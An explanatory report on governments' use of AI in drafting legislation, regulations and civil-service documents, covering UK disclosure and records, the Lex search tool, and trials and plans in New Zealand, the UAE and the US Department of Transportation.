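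The Home Office has a rule that comes closer to disclosure. Sarah Jones, a minister there, wrote that "where AI tools are used this must be made clear", according to Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2026). She didn't say to whom, so either a note to a line manager or a line at the top of a published document would satisfy the rule as she put it. She also didn't mention legislation, so it is unclear whether the rule covers instructions for a bill. If it does, counsel would at least know when part of what they received came from a model.

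### Records and freedom of information

Any disclosure rule depends on somebody knowing that AI was used, and the government mostly doesn't keep track. In January 2025 the health department told an MP that it did not hold a record of all the uses of AI by its officials and ministers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2025). The Commons bill office also keeps no record of Copilot use, Smith said.

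The government also does not count how many answers to written questions its staff research or draft with AI. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the Lords, confirmed this in February 2026 and said there was no specific cross-government policy on it (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). It is therefore quite possible that AI helped to write some of the 19 replies about its use in drafting legislation.

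Freedom of information law offers an unreliable way round this. In January 2025 somebody asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used it for work. The department refused, explaining in its *Response* (2025) that the history mixed personal and official prompts, and that separating them would exceed the cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. But it accepted that his official prompts and the replies counted as government information, and said it could supply those in plain text if the requester narrowed the request.

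New Scientist obtained records of Kyle's ChatGPT prompts. According to The Independent, he had asked why small businesses in the UK were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. These questions are fairly harmless and unsurprising. The important principle is that a minister's conversation with a chatbot about official business can be subject to the same law as an email.

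That principle has not led to the release of other ministers' records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) shows that an April 2025 request for ministers' exchanges with chatbots across the government was refused the next month. Departments also can't release records they haven't kept, and Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a New Scientist report that departments did not retain the prompts civil servants typed into Redbox. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the firm, was surprised that the government couldn't retrieve them. He said that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before they archive them, but that good practice would still favour keeping many of them.

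The Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold legal advice and material about policy in development, unless the public interest favours release. Counsel's drafting files for a bill would probably fall under both exemptions, so a member of the public has a poor chance of seeing an AI model's draft of a clause, even if it is still on file.

### The argument for disclosure

Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, called for disclosure two months before Dunn's article. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, quoted her as wanting "some kind of transparency and accountability" about what officials would declare, when and how. She was talking mainly about tools that sort consultation responses, and she thought people still had to check that the themes a model found were accurate. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie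 School in Berlin, told him that governments need systems that auditors can examine, with a person who can answer for "who did what, when". A government spokesperson replied that guidelines and audits were ensuring responsible use.

In its written answers, the government argues more fully that a human remains responsible for every draft, so it matters less what that person used to write it. This argument has some merit. A court applies the words of an Act regardless of who wrote them, and a bad clause does as much damage whether it came from a lawyer or a model. Copilot is also built into the word processor, so if every document had to declare any help from AI, nearly all of them would soon carry the same label and readers would ignore it.

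But responsibility mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and only if someone can find the person responsible. An Act doesn't name its drafter, so the "lead human drafter" is answerable to colleagues and ministers but not directly to the public. Disclosure can help earlier. If a department told the committee considering the imaginary bill on accident figures that a model had proposed the 250-staff threshold, some MP would surely ask why it was 250. Otherwise, the committee would assume that a minister had chosen the number for a reason.

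This suggests a narrower rule than labelling everything. Drafters could note in the file whenever a model supplied the wording of a clause, and departments could tell Parliament when that wording settled a point that ministers had not considered. This would take little work, and it would have let the government give a clear answer about the Act. But drafters would have to notice that the wording made a policy choice, and if they had noticed, they would probably have asked the minister anyway. The note would still give someone else a chance to catch the choice.

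Leaving disclosure to individuals doesn't seem to work. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes how researchers there and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden trained AI detectors on thousands of British and Swedish political motions. They analysed about 4,200 motions from Westminster and found that a growing number showed signs of help from an LLM, but none of the politicians had disclosed using AI. Detectors can be wrong about any single text, and motions are not law.

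## Lex and the drafting of bills

Most of the AI that departments described to Parliament was ordinary office software such as Copilot. The government also has a tool for legislation called Lex. i.AI developed it with the Ministry of Justice, the Government Legal Department and the National Archives, which publishes British laws online. According to UKAuthority's *i.Ai develops Lex tool for legislative drafting*, the prototype's two main features were searching legislation by meaning and drafting explanatory notes for government bills. Neither feature writes clauses, so the headline overstates Lex's role in drafting laws.

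### How Lex finds the law

Keyword searches work badly for people who don't know which words the law uses. Somebody worried about drones near airports might search for "drone" and miss the rules on "unmanned aircraft". Whittaker's *Can AI be used to improve drafting new laws?* quotes a similar example from i.AI, a search for tax rules on people who have "recently arrived in the UK from abroad".

To make such searches work, i.AI first split the statute book into sections, because a section usually deals with one point while an Act may deal with fifty. By January 2025 the database held over 1.5 million sections and 63,000 court cases, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Parlex and Lex*.

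Software called an embedding model then turns each section into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. An embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and developers train the model so that passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

Lists of two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the section on unmanned aircraft becomes (0.8, 0.2) and a section on farm tenancies becomes (0.1, 0.9). When a user asks about drones near airports, the same model converts the question too, say to (0.9, 0.1). A common way to measure closeness is to treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

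cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The question scores 0.99 against the aircraft section and 0.22 against the farm section, so the aircraft section comes first in the results. Lex combines this with ordinary word matching, which helps users who know the exact term.

Finally, an LLM answers the question using the best-matching sections, which it cites. DSIT's *Parlex*, the official record for Lex's sister tool, describes much the same sequence. The main risks it lists are that the search may miss something relevant and that the summary may be inaccurate or leave out crucial context.

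When Acts are split into sections, a search about drones can miss the definition of "aircraft", which may be in an interpretation section at the far end of the Act that doesn't much resemble the question. The model therefore has to search several times. In *UK Legal Research with Lex API*, its instructions for models that use the service, i.AI tells them to look for relevant Acts first, then sections, then amendments, then explanatory notes. It also tells them to try several phrasings and to read a section before citing it, since a title such as "Interpretation" could appear in almost any Act.

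A model can easily get amendments wrong even when it has retrieved the right section. A later Act can "disapply" a section, meaning that it stops applying in certain cases although its wording stays the same. i.AI's example is section 3 of the Human Rights Act, which the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 disapplies in specific contexts. A model that quoted section 3 perfectly could still give a prisoner's lawyer the wrong answer. i.AI tells models to check for changes to the whole Act as well as to the section, but the amendment records are sparse before about 2002.

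### What Lex has become

In the January 2025 version, a civil servant typed a question into an interface called Lexplorer and got an analysis with citations. Since then, i.AI has turned Lex into something closer to a search service for other AI tools. It has published the code and opened an interface that anyone can connect to an assistant such as Claude or Copilot. Lex supplies the law and the user's own model writes the answer, so the answers can improve whenever the user gets a better model. By contrast, Parlex was still using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 when DSIT published its record in December 2025.

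The collection has also grown. *Lex*, the description that accompanies the code, lists 220,000 Acts and statutory instruments going back to 1267, 892,000 amendments and 89,000 explanatory notes. It also lists 70,000 court judgments, but i.AI has switched those off while it waits for a licence from the National Archives. This gap matters because courts decide what disputed words in an Act mean. i.AI also used AI to digitise laws from before 1963, so a lawyer who relies on one of them should check the original.

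i.AI classes Lex as live but also calls it an experimental service that nobody should build anything important on. In January 2026 Brecknell reported that it was not yet in wide use across government. DSIT counted about 400 pilot users of Parlex, but there seems to be no such figure for Lex. The OPC took part in research sessions for the prototype, which doesn't tell us whether its drafters use Lex on live bills.

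### Lex Graph

A drafter who is about to change a section of an Act often needs to find every other provision that refers to it. Search by meaning can miss these provisions because it finds sections that resemble a question, and a provision may have little in common with the section it refers to. i.AI built Lex Graph, a map of the links between laws, for this purpose. *i.AI builds knowledge graph of UK legislation* (Say, 2025) reported that the graph had more than 820,000 points, each one a law or a provision, and 2.2 million connections. If a bill repealed section 7 of an Act, the graph could list the provisions elsewhere that mention section 7 and might need to change too.

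The list may be incomplete. According to *Lex Graph*, the notes that accompany the code, the connections come mainly from explicit references in the National Archives' files. The software can miss implied links and make mistakes with ambiguous citations or with amendments that apply only under certain conditions. i.AI says nobody should rely on the software for legal advice.

The Down Syndrome Act 2022 contained the kind of link that such a graph could easily miss. Diggory Bailey, a director at the OPC, described the case to the House of Lords Constitution Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The Act referred to the NHS Commissioning Board, but another Act, which received royal assent within seconds of it, renamed that body NHS England. Because the reference named an organisation rather than citing a section, a plain word search would probably have been more useful than the graph.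 Bailey thought the outdated name did little practical harm, since any court would have known which body Parliament meant, and ministers later used a power in the other Act to correct it.

### How a model drafts an explanatory note

A clause that amends an older Act can be unreadable on its own. An MP can't tell what "In section 9(2), omit paragraph (b)" changes without seeing section 9. To explain the clause, a model needs the current text of the older Act as well, which retrieval supplies. The model then describes the change in plain language and an official checks the result. New Zealand's drafting office has tried much the same approach, according to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws*.

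i.AI seems to have published little about how its own feature worked, and it may have dropped it. Brecknell still described Lex as including a notes generator in January 2026, but the description published with the code covers only searching existing notes. A user could connect a chatbot to Lex and ask it for a note anyway.

The example below is invented, as is the Act it amends. Suppose the Workplace Accidents Act 2015 defines a "large employer" as one with at least 500 workers, and an amendment in 2021 lowered that to 250. The Act also defines "worker" to include agency workers. A new bill contains this clause:

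> **3 Publication of accident figures**
>
> After section 4 of the Workplace Accidents Act 2015 insert—
>
> "**4A** (1) The Secretary of State may by notice require a large employer to publish the number of serious accidents to its workers in a specified year.
>
> (2) The employer may leave out any accident notified to the police under section 7."

A model might write this note:

> Clause 3 inserts new section 4A into the Workplace Accidents Act 2015. It requires employers with 500 or more employees to publish the number of serious accidents each year. Employers may leave out accidents notified to the police under section 6.

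The note reads well and contains four errors.

| Error | Wording in the note | Correct position | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cross-reference | "section 6" | Section 7 | Compare every number with the clause |
| Outdated version of the Act | "500 or more" | 250 since 2021 | Look up amendments to the definition |
| Missed definition | "employees" | Workers, including agency workers | Look up every defined term |
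| Changed legal effect | "requires" employers to publish "each year" | Employers publish only if the minister sends a notice | Read the note against the clause, word by word |

A simple program could catch the wrong section number without an LLM. Retrieval should fix the outdated threshold if the records include the 2021 amendment and the model searches for it. Jersey's drafters have a tool that marks each defined term in a draft and shows its meaning in a pop-up, according to the Legislative Drafting Office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026). The office built the tool partly because readers may not realise that a definition exists. It reports that chatbots also struggle with definitions and cross-references.

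The most serious error in the note is that it changes the clause's legal effect. Under the clause, no employer has to publish anything until the minister sends a notice, and a minister who dislikes the policy could choose never to send one. The note describes an automatic duty to publish. This mistake is also hard to notice because many real laws create automatic duties, which makes the note's description plausible.

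A good model in late 2026 would quite likely get all of this right for such a short clause, and a second model could check its work. Long bills are harder. If a set of notes contains 1,000 statements about the law and 99.5% are correct, the official checking them still has to find the five that are wrong.

The mismatch between the note and the clause can also reveal a mistake in the clause. If the department had wanted an automatic duty all along, an official comparing the two might notice the error and have the clause corrected before the bill reaches Parliament. Using a model to write notes on an early draft is therefore a cheap way to test how the draft reads.

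The closest published test comes from Romania. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes how six models wrote explanatory statements for 15 changes to Romanian law, five times each. Another LLM graded the results from 1 to 5. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-chat, scored about 4.6 for closeness in meaning to the official statements but only 4.1 and 4.25 for factual alignment. So their statements were somewhat better at resembling the official ones than at getting the facts right, which is also the problem with the invented note. But an LLM is an imperfect grader, and both models are well behind the best now available. Romanian statements also argue for a change, whereas British notes describe what each clause does.

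### The OPC's view of AI

In her January 2026 interview, Jessica de Mounteney was positive about tools like Lex but said that LLMs "can't do the analysis required to interrogate policy proposals", so she thought they could not draft legislation for complex ideas. She told Brecknell that drafting offices across the Commonwealth were all finding the same limit.

De Mounteney had already told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that she expected AI to help find "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend Acts by statutory instrument and which the official legislation website can't search for. She also expected it to help produce Keeling schedules, which show how an existing Act would read if a bill's amendments became law. An MP looking at a Keeling schedule for the invented clause would see section 4A in its place in the 2015 Act. De Mounteney said these schedules had become rare because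 they take so long to produce, and that the OPC was working on using "advanced computer processes" to make them. She thought nothing else would help parliamentarians scrutinise legislation as much. Software can do much of this work by following the bill's instructions exactly, so it may not need an LLM.

Her doubt was about turning a policy idea into a finished clause, so an LLM could still have supplied some words in Dunn's unnamed Act.

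The OPC does not appear to have revised her view in public since January. The Cabinet Office's answer in May, republished by Parallel Parliament, was mainly about checking drafts. Checking a draft is easier than testing a policy proposal, because the draft already exists and a model can search it for contradictions. In a July talk to law reformers, *A view from Legislative Counsel embedded within a law reform agency*, de Mounteney (2026) listed "testing policy more generally" among the jobs of drafters who work at the Law Commission, but her slides don't mention AI.

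Other drafting offices were still cautious in 2026. In May, the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel described the office as "trialling the adoption" of AI. Michelle Daley, the president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, said in August that AI is a tool that needs a "skilled artisan", because drafting a law requires an understanding of the society it is for. In The Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), she added that AI's answers about British law should be "fairly accurate" because the laws are online, but that they are only a starting point for research. These people know the work better than almost anyone, but they also have some interest in believing that a machine can't do it, and none of them cited a test.

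*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a legal theory paper from September, likewise calls the abilities of commercial LLMs to draft law "currently limited". But its discussion of what LLMs can do in law relies partly on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the paper is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The law professor Cary Coglianese makes a more theoretical objection in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, where he argues that LLMs can't supply policy judgment because they only predict a sensible next word. But predicting the next word of a good legal argument can require working out the argument, so the way a model produces text doesn't settle how well it can analyse a problem. His other point, that policy choices have to fit real-world problems, is stronger, because a model's only information about a department's problem comes from its training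 data and whatever somebody gives it.

Better evidence comes from the US Congress, where staff have been sending AI-written bills to the House's professional drafters. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who ran that drafting office until 2024, on what goes wrong. A bill that gives people money through the tax system might use a credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and Ballou expects AI to "miss those nuances". Choosing a deduction instead of a credit would give more to the better off. At British tax rates, a £1,000 deduction from taxable income is worth £400 to somebody who pays 40% tax on it and £200 to somebody who pays 20%, whereas a £1,000 credit is worth the same to both.

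Any current chatbot can explain that difference if asked, but problems arise when a staffer asks for a bill and the model writes one without mentioning it. The American experience is therefore better evidence of how hurried people use these tools than of what the tools could do for an experienced drafter. TaxProf Blog similarly suggests that AI might work much better as one tool in a back-and-forth with experts than as the only step between an idea and a bill.

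De Mounteney's claim covers two abilities. The first is spotting what a proposal leaves open. If a good model is given the plan to make large employers publish accident figures and told to list the unanswered questions before drafting, it will almost certainly ask how large an employer must be and whether agency workers count. If she meant that LLMs can't do even this, her claim is probably out of date.

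The other ability is knowing which of thirty reasonable questions could make the bill fail, and then getting a minister to answer it. Counsel may remember why the same thing failed when another department tried it in 2009. She can also tell from a vague reply that two ministers disagree. Better models will help with some of this if departments give them the files, but part of it depends on access and trust rather than intelligence, so her view most likely still holds here.

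The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) could test fairly cheaply whether a current model can generate useful questions about a department's drafting instructions. It could give the model the instructions for twenty old bills, have it list questions for the department, and compare them with the questions that counsel actually asked. Former drafters could judge which of the model's extra questions were worth asking. The instructions are confidential, so the office would have to run the test on a secure system, but it could publish the score without the files. No drafting office seems to have published results from a test like this.

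### How new drafters will learn

De Mounteney's other worry is about how drafters learn, and it would remain even if the models became very good. Drafters develop their skills over many years, and she told Brecknell that an office which automates a lot of junior work has to think about how to replace "that ability to learn". This is more pressing because she expects about a fifth of the OPC's drafters to retire.

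The tasks that are easiest to automate, such as finding references to a renamed body, are probably also good practice for beginners. Tracing a definition through six Acts by hand teaches a drafter how the statute book fits together, and later helps them sense where a model's answer might be wrong. Juniors who have only corrected a model's drafts may not develop that sense, which the office will need most when the model makes a subtle mistake.

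Some automation, such as software that produces Keeling schedules, would take little practice away from junior drafters, because hardly anyone produces these schedules now. The software might also teach them something by showing them straight away how their amendments would change the older Act.

The decline of tax drafting in Congress suggests that the order of work matters at least as much as the technology. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their choices and the alternatives before he wrote any legislative text. In the mid-1990s, the tax committee began to require legislative text before its members met to settle a bill, and drafts started to arrive before anyone had finished working out the policy. TaxProf Blog describes AI-written bills as possibly the last stage of this loss of skill, which began decades before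 chatbots.

British departments still normally send counsel instructions in prose, so the two sides have to discuss the policy first. If departments began sending clauses from a chatbot, counsel would spend more time repairing text and less time asking what the minister wanted, and junior counsel would learn to do the same. There is no sign yet that departments are doing this widely. Within the OPC, juniors could write their own version of a clause before looking at a model's. They would still get the practice and a second opinion, though the office would save less time.

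## Trials and plans in other countries

New Zealand's drafting office has been much more open than Britain's about its experiments with AI. It tried AI on a modest task, writing explanatory notes, and published its code. The US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini do most of the work of writing regulations, and the public found out from a news report based on internal records. The United Arab Emirates announced the most ambitious plan, but it is hard to tell how much of it has been put into practice.

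### New Zealand's explanatory notes

The Parliamentary Counsel Office (PCO), which drafts and publishes New Zealand's laws, has about 100 staff and no software developers. It therefore paid five companies a fixed $25,000 each to try to solve five problems, which it described briefly instead of writing long specifications. The contracts allowed the office to publish the specifications, research reports and code. Andy Neale, one of its deputy chief executives, explained this approach at a March 2026 event recorded in the Ministry for Regulation's *AI in action*.

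The technology company Catalyst tried using AI to write explanatory notes for bills in New Zealand, where legislative drafters write these notes themselves, unlike in Britain. According to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the company first gave a model whole bills, but the notes needed a lot of correction. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments but not enough with long bills. Giving the model one clause at a time worked best.

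In the finished prototype, ordinary software reads the bill and the Act it amends, both of which the office already stores in a structured format. The model writes only the summaries. A drafter can ask for another version, edit it and export it.

Because the model works clause by clause, it will guess at any definition that the ordinary software doesn't supply from elsewhere. The quality of the notes therefore depends heavily on that software. Apolitical points out that a government without laws in a structured format would struggle to copy the approach.

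Catalyst tried models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. The larger models generally wrote better notes, but they cost more and their mistakes were harder to catch. The company then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model by training it further on 200 pieces of New Zealand legislation as examples of the task. The prototype ran on servers in New Zealand so that confidential drafts would not have to leave the country.

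Catalyst also let drafters compare several versions of a note, to discourage them from accepting the first one. Comparing versions should help them catch random errors, but should help less with an error that every version shares. If the software supplies an outdated threshold, all the versions will probably repeat it.

The quality of the notes is harder to judge. Catalyst reports that staff could review and refine the drafts efficiently, but it sells this kind of work, and neither its account nor Apolitical's gives an error rate or any scores from drafters. Nobody measured time savings either, though Neale has suggested that halving the time needed to write a note would count as success. Catalyst also says the method can handle any type of legislation, but Apolitical reports that the trial covered only bills that amend existing Acts, so the broader claim seems untested.

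The office was satisfied enough to continue, and by March 2026 it was developing the notes tool for real use. None of the other four projects had got that far. The office had begun with published bills, which Neale said greatly reduced the risk. Published bills also come with official notes to compare with the model's, although the comparison would overstate the model's ability if it had seen those notes in training.

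In another of the five projects, a company called Ackama built a set of small AI checkers that comment on a draft. Drafters can switch each one on or off. One covers commencement clauses, which set the date when a law takes effect, because drafters had said that beginners need years to get good at them. The project was originally about plain language, but the office found that other drafting rules mattered more and began turning it into a general quality checker. That finding was fairly good value for $25,000. Juniors using a checker like this would also still get the practice that Jessica de Mounteney fears they will lose.

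### The Emirati plan

The news story that amused British officials in April 2025 was about the Emirati cabinet's decision on 14 April to set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the office would use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that AI would write new laws as well as revise old ones. The radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 reported that the government hoped to cut the time legislation takes by up to 70%.

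Press coverage soon made stronger claims. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) reported on 25 April that the country had already introduced AI to draft, review and amend legislation, and that the system was expected to "automate 70% of lawmaking". But lawmaking could take 70% less time without 70% of the work being automated. If a law that now takes ten months took three, most of the saving could come from quicker approvals or from finding conflicts with other laws sooner, and people might still do all the drafting.

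The UAE government itself described the system more cautiously. On 12 May officials presented it to more than 120 leaders from federal and local bodies. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) records that the system "will be designed and built", so it did not yet exist in full. Officials expected it to shorten the process from months to weeks and to simulate a regulation's effects before the government issued it. They said human legislators would still approve every law.

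A month after the announcement, the Emirates had a new office and a plan. The General Secretariat's account does not mention any test of the system or any law it had helped to write. If the British official's story is true, the joke about getting there before the Emirates was fair.

The Emirates could also move fast more easily than Britain. Their Federal National Council can debate bills but cannot block them, so an AI-written draft would face less opposition there than in the Commons.

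### Gemini at the US Department of Transportation

The US Congress often leaves the details of a law to federal agencies, which issue regulations much as British ministers make statutory instruments. The Department of Transportation's regulations include safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains.

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's LLM. ProPublica had seen department records and interviewed six staff. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December, where the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work.

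Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that a draft rule "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes". He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone".

The demonstration fell short of these ambitions. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. A good model in late 2026 could easily write that text, but keywords identify only the topic, so the model would have to make up the policy.

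The presenter expected staff to catch any errors, and one employee concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department also had fewer people to do this, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Donald Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules.

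One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading the way, and one described such talk as mostly marketing.

Reports from other agencies since then suggest that AI is spreading through American rulemaking, though often in smaller roles. By August the Department of Transportation was using AI to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The US Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*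 (2026). In May, Skerry wrote in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, that nobody yet knew whether a rule written by Gemini would survive a court challenge.

### How Britain compares

British ministers told Parliament that officials mostly use AI to check drafts that people have written. The Department of Transportation instead planned to have AI write drafts and people check them.

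| | What the AI writes | Who checks it | Is its use disclosed? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | First drafts of explanatory notes | The drafter | Yes, the office publicised the trial | A report and code, but no measured time savings |
| US Department of Transportation | Planned: most of a proposed rule, including the justification | Department staff, then the White House; the public can comment | ProPublica revealed the drafting plan; agencies must publish lists of their AI uses | Attendees described a demonstration to the press |
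| United Arab Emirates | Planned: new laws and amendments | Human legislators | The government announced the plan | The May 2025 presentation gave expected benefits only |
| Britain | Mostly comments on drafts; the Lex prototype also wrote explanatory notes | A "lead human drafter" | In general terms, when MPs asked | Little about how well Lex's notes worked |

New Zealand's trial is the most similar to the UK's work, because Lex's notes feature did much the same job. The UK could publish a similar report on Lex without revealing anything confidential, as long as the report used old bills.

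None of these governments appears to label the passages that AI wrote. Like Britain's public register, the American lists, which Congress required in 2022, cover tools and uses rather than particular documents. New Zealand was open about its prototype, but a member of its parliament would still need a label to know whether a model had drafted the notes to a particular bill.

### Legal challenges to AI-drafted rules

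Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that he was shocked by how casually officials acknowledged using AI. He warned that a judge can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency doesn't follow the required procedures. He said agencies can use AI but can't sacrifice so much quality for speed.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish its proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones, and justify the final rule in detail. Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) explains that final rules often run to hundreds of pages and that courts closely check them for errors of fact and logic. The presenter at the December demonstration reportedly dismissed most of this explanatory text as "word salad", but agencies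 rely on it in court.

The leading case involved the same department. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the department's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. A repeal therefore needs good reasons just as a new rule does, which is a problem for an administration that hopes to use AI to cut regulations quickly. An LLM told to justify a repeal could easily write a long, persuasive justification that leaves out the obvious alternative.

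The Act lists breaking the required procedure and reasoning badly as separate grounds for a challenge, but Wallach's remark combines them. Using Gemini doesn't in itself skip a step in the procedure, so if the department publishes Gemini's draft, waits for comments and answers them properly, a challenger will probably have to attack the reasoning.

A court can most easily throw out an AI-drafted rule when the text contains a mistake. If a rule relies on a crash study that Gemini invented, a court can throw out the rule just as it could if an employee had made the study up. *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, from the pro-deregulation Americans for Prosperity Foundation, says AI has great potential for finding duplicated rules, but warns that a court could reject a rule over a minor, easily corrected error.

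It would be harder to argue that a rule with sound text is unlawful because officials only proofread it. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, thinks this argument is reasonable but admits it is untested. Agencies must legally weigh the relevant factors and consider comments, and courts have insisted that responsibility for policy stays with "the agency rather than the computer".

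On the other hand, senior officials have always approved documents that other people wrote. Agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, as a post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, points out. American courts are also reluctant to question officials about their private reasoning, so a challenger would need other evidence that nobody had thought about the rule. Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, may have supplied some by telling staff that the rules need only be good enough. That remark will make it harder for the department to convince a judge that it reasoned carefully.

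Some critics object that nobody can see how an LLM reaches its conclusions. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, made this point at a panel in July, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). This seems less of a problem for drafting, because a court mainly looks at the reasons and evidence the agency gives, and nobody can see how a human drafter thinks either. It is a bigger problem when the hidden step is itself a decision, such as treating an objection as irrelevant.

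Ascher's *First Principles* essay proposes that agencies shouldn't use an LLM where checking its answer takes as much work as producing one. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits a particular judgment, but confirming that it fits every relevant judgment would mean doing the research again. So a 20-minute draft could still need weeks of checking, and an agency gains little by producing drafts faster than its staff can check them.

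A challenger has to find out how an agency used AI before a judge can object to it. Ascher concedes on the same blog that it isn't obvious that the law requires agencies to disclose every use. He suggests that members of the public demand disclosure in their comments on a proposed rule, because the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to their arguments.

### British regulations in court

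British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so the Act in Will Dunn's story is safe from this kind of challenge, whoever wrote it. But they can quash statutory instruments, even ones that both Houses have approved. In 2017 the Supreme Court quashed an order setting employment tribunal fees, because the fees prevented people from bringing claims.

Much of the American risk doesn't apply in Britain, which has no general equivalent of the Administrative Procedure Act. Ministers don't normally have to consult on an instrument unless the parent Act requires it or the government has led people to expect it. If they do consult, they must consider the replies conscientiously, so careless use of AI to review them could cause legal trouble. But ministers rarely have to publish anything like the American justification. Someone challenging a British instrument might have only a short explanatory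 memorandum to search for an invented study, compared with perhaps 300 pages in the US. A false statement in the memorandum would not normally make the instrument unlawful by itself.

The risk that most clearly applies to the UK too is that an instrument goes beyond the powers in its parent Act. Suppose an Act lets ministers make regulations about how employers publish the number of serious accidents. An official asks a model for a draft, and the model adds a duty to publish the cause of each accident, because similar laws elsewhere have one. The duty may be a good idea, but the Act doesn't allow it, so a court could quash that part. The parliamentary committee that checks instruments might well notice the problem first.

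The argument about officials who only proofread may apply here in a weaker form. Some Acts require a minister to consider particular matters, such as the cost to small firms, before making regulations. If an official pasted in a model's threshold and nobody considered those costs, the regulations could be unlawful. This would be hard to prove, and a challenger normally has three months at most to bring a case. But a department defending a case must explain candidly to the court how it reached its decision, so a case could reveal a use of AI that a freedom of information request had not, although legal advice would normally stay confidential.

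British departments are therefore under less legal pressure than American agencies to make sure an AI-written justification is sound. A regulation within the minister's powers will probably stand even if a model wrote a bad argument for it.

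## AI in briefings, emails and other everyday documents

Most of what civil servants write consists of emails, meeting notes, letters and submissions (short papers that ask a minister for a decision), and never comes before a judge or a committee of MPs. Civil servants in central government came to use LLMs routinely through this work, and the government has tested LLMs on it with far more people than any drafting office has.

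### From Redbox to Copilot

Redbox, named after the red cases that carry ministers' papers, was the first of the government's own tools to spread widely. According to i.AI's early blog post *Welcome to the i.AI*, a civil servant came up with the idea at a hackathon, an event for building quick prototypes, hosted by Number 10's data science team. At the time, the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, and officials had no LLM they could use with documents marked "Official Sensitive".

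Officials could use Redbox to summarise a long report, turn rough notes into sentences or shorten a speech, with a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. i.AI deliberately added very little to those models. Redbox didn't search the internet, and it converted every uploaded file to plain text, which could lose tables and footnotes. A summary of an impact assessment might therefore miss the figures in its tables.

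Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024) tried Redbox in July 2024, starting with summaries of ten transcripts. The study rated the results as generally good, with some poorer answers, and used them to support its own analysis rather than replace it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted about 2,000 Redbox users in February 2025, with roughly 150 more joining each week. More than 6,000 civil servants had used Redbox by the time i.AI retired it later that year. They held about 150,000 chats, an average of about 25 each, which suggests that many used it only occasionally. Redbox kept their prompts for 30 days, and even its administrators couldn't access them. That helps explain why the government couldn't retrieve old prompts for New Scientist.

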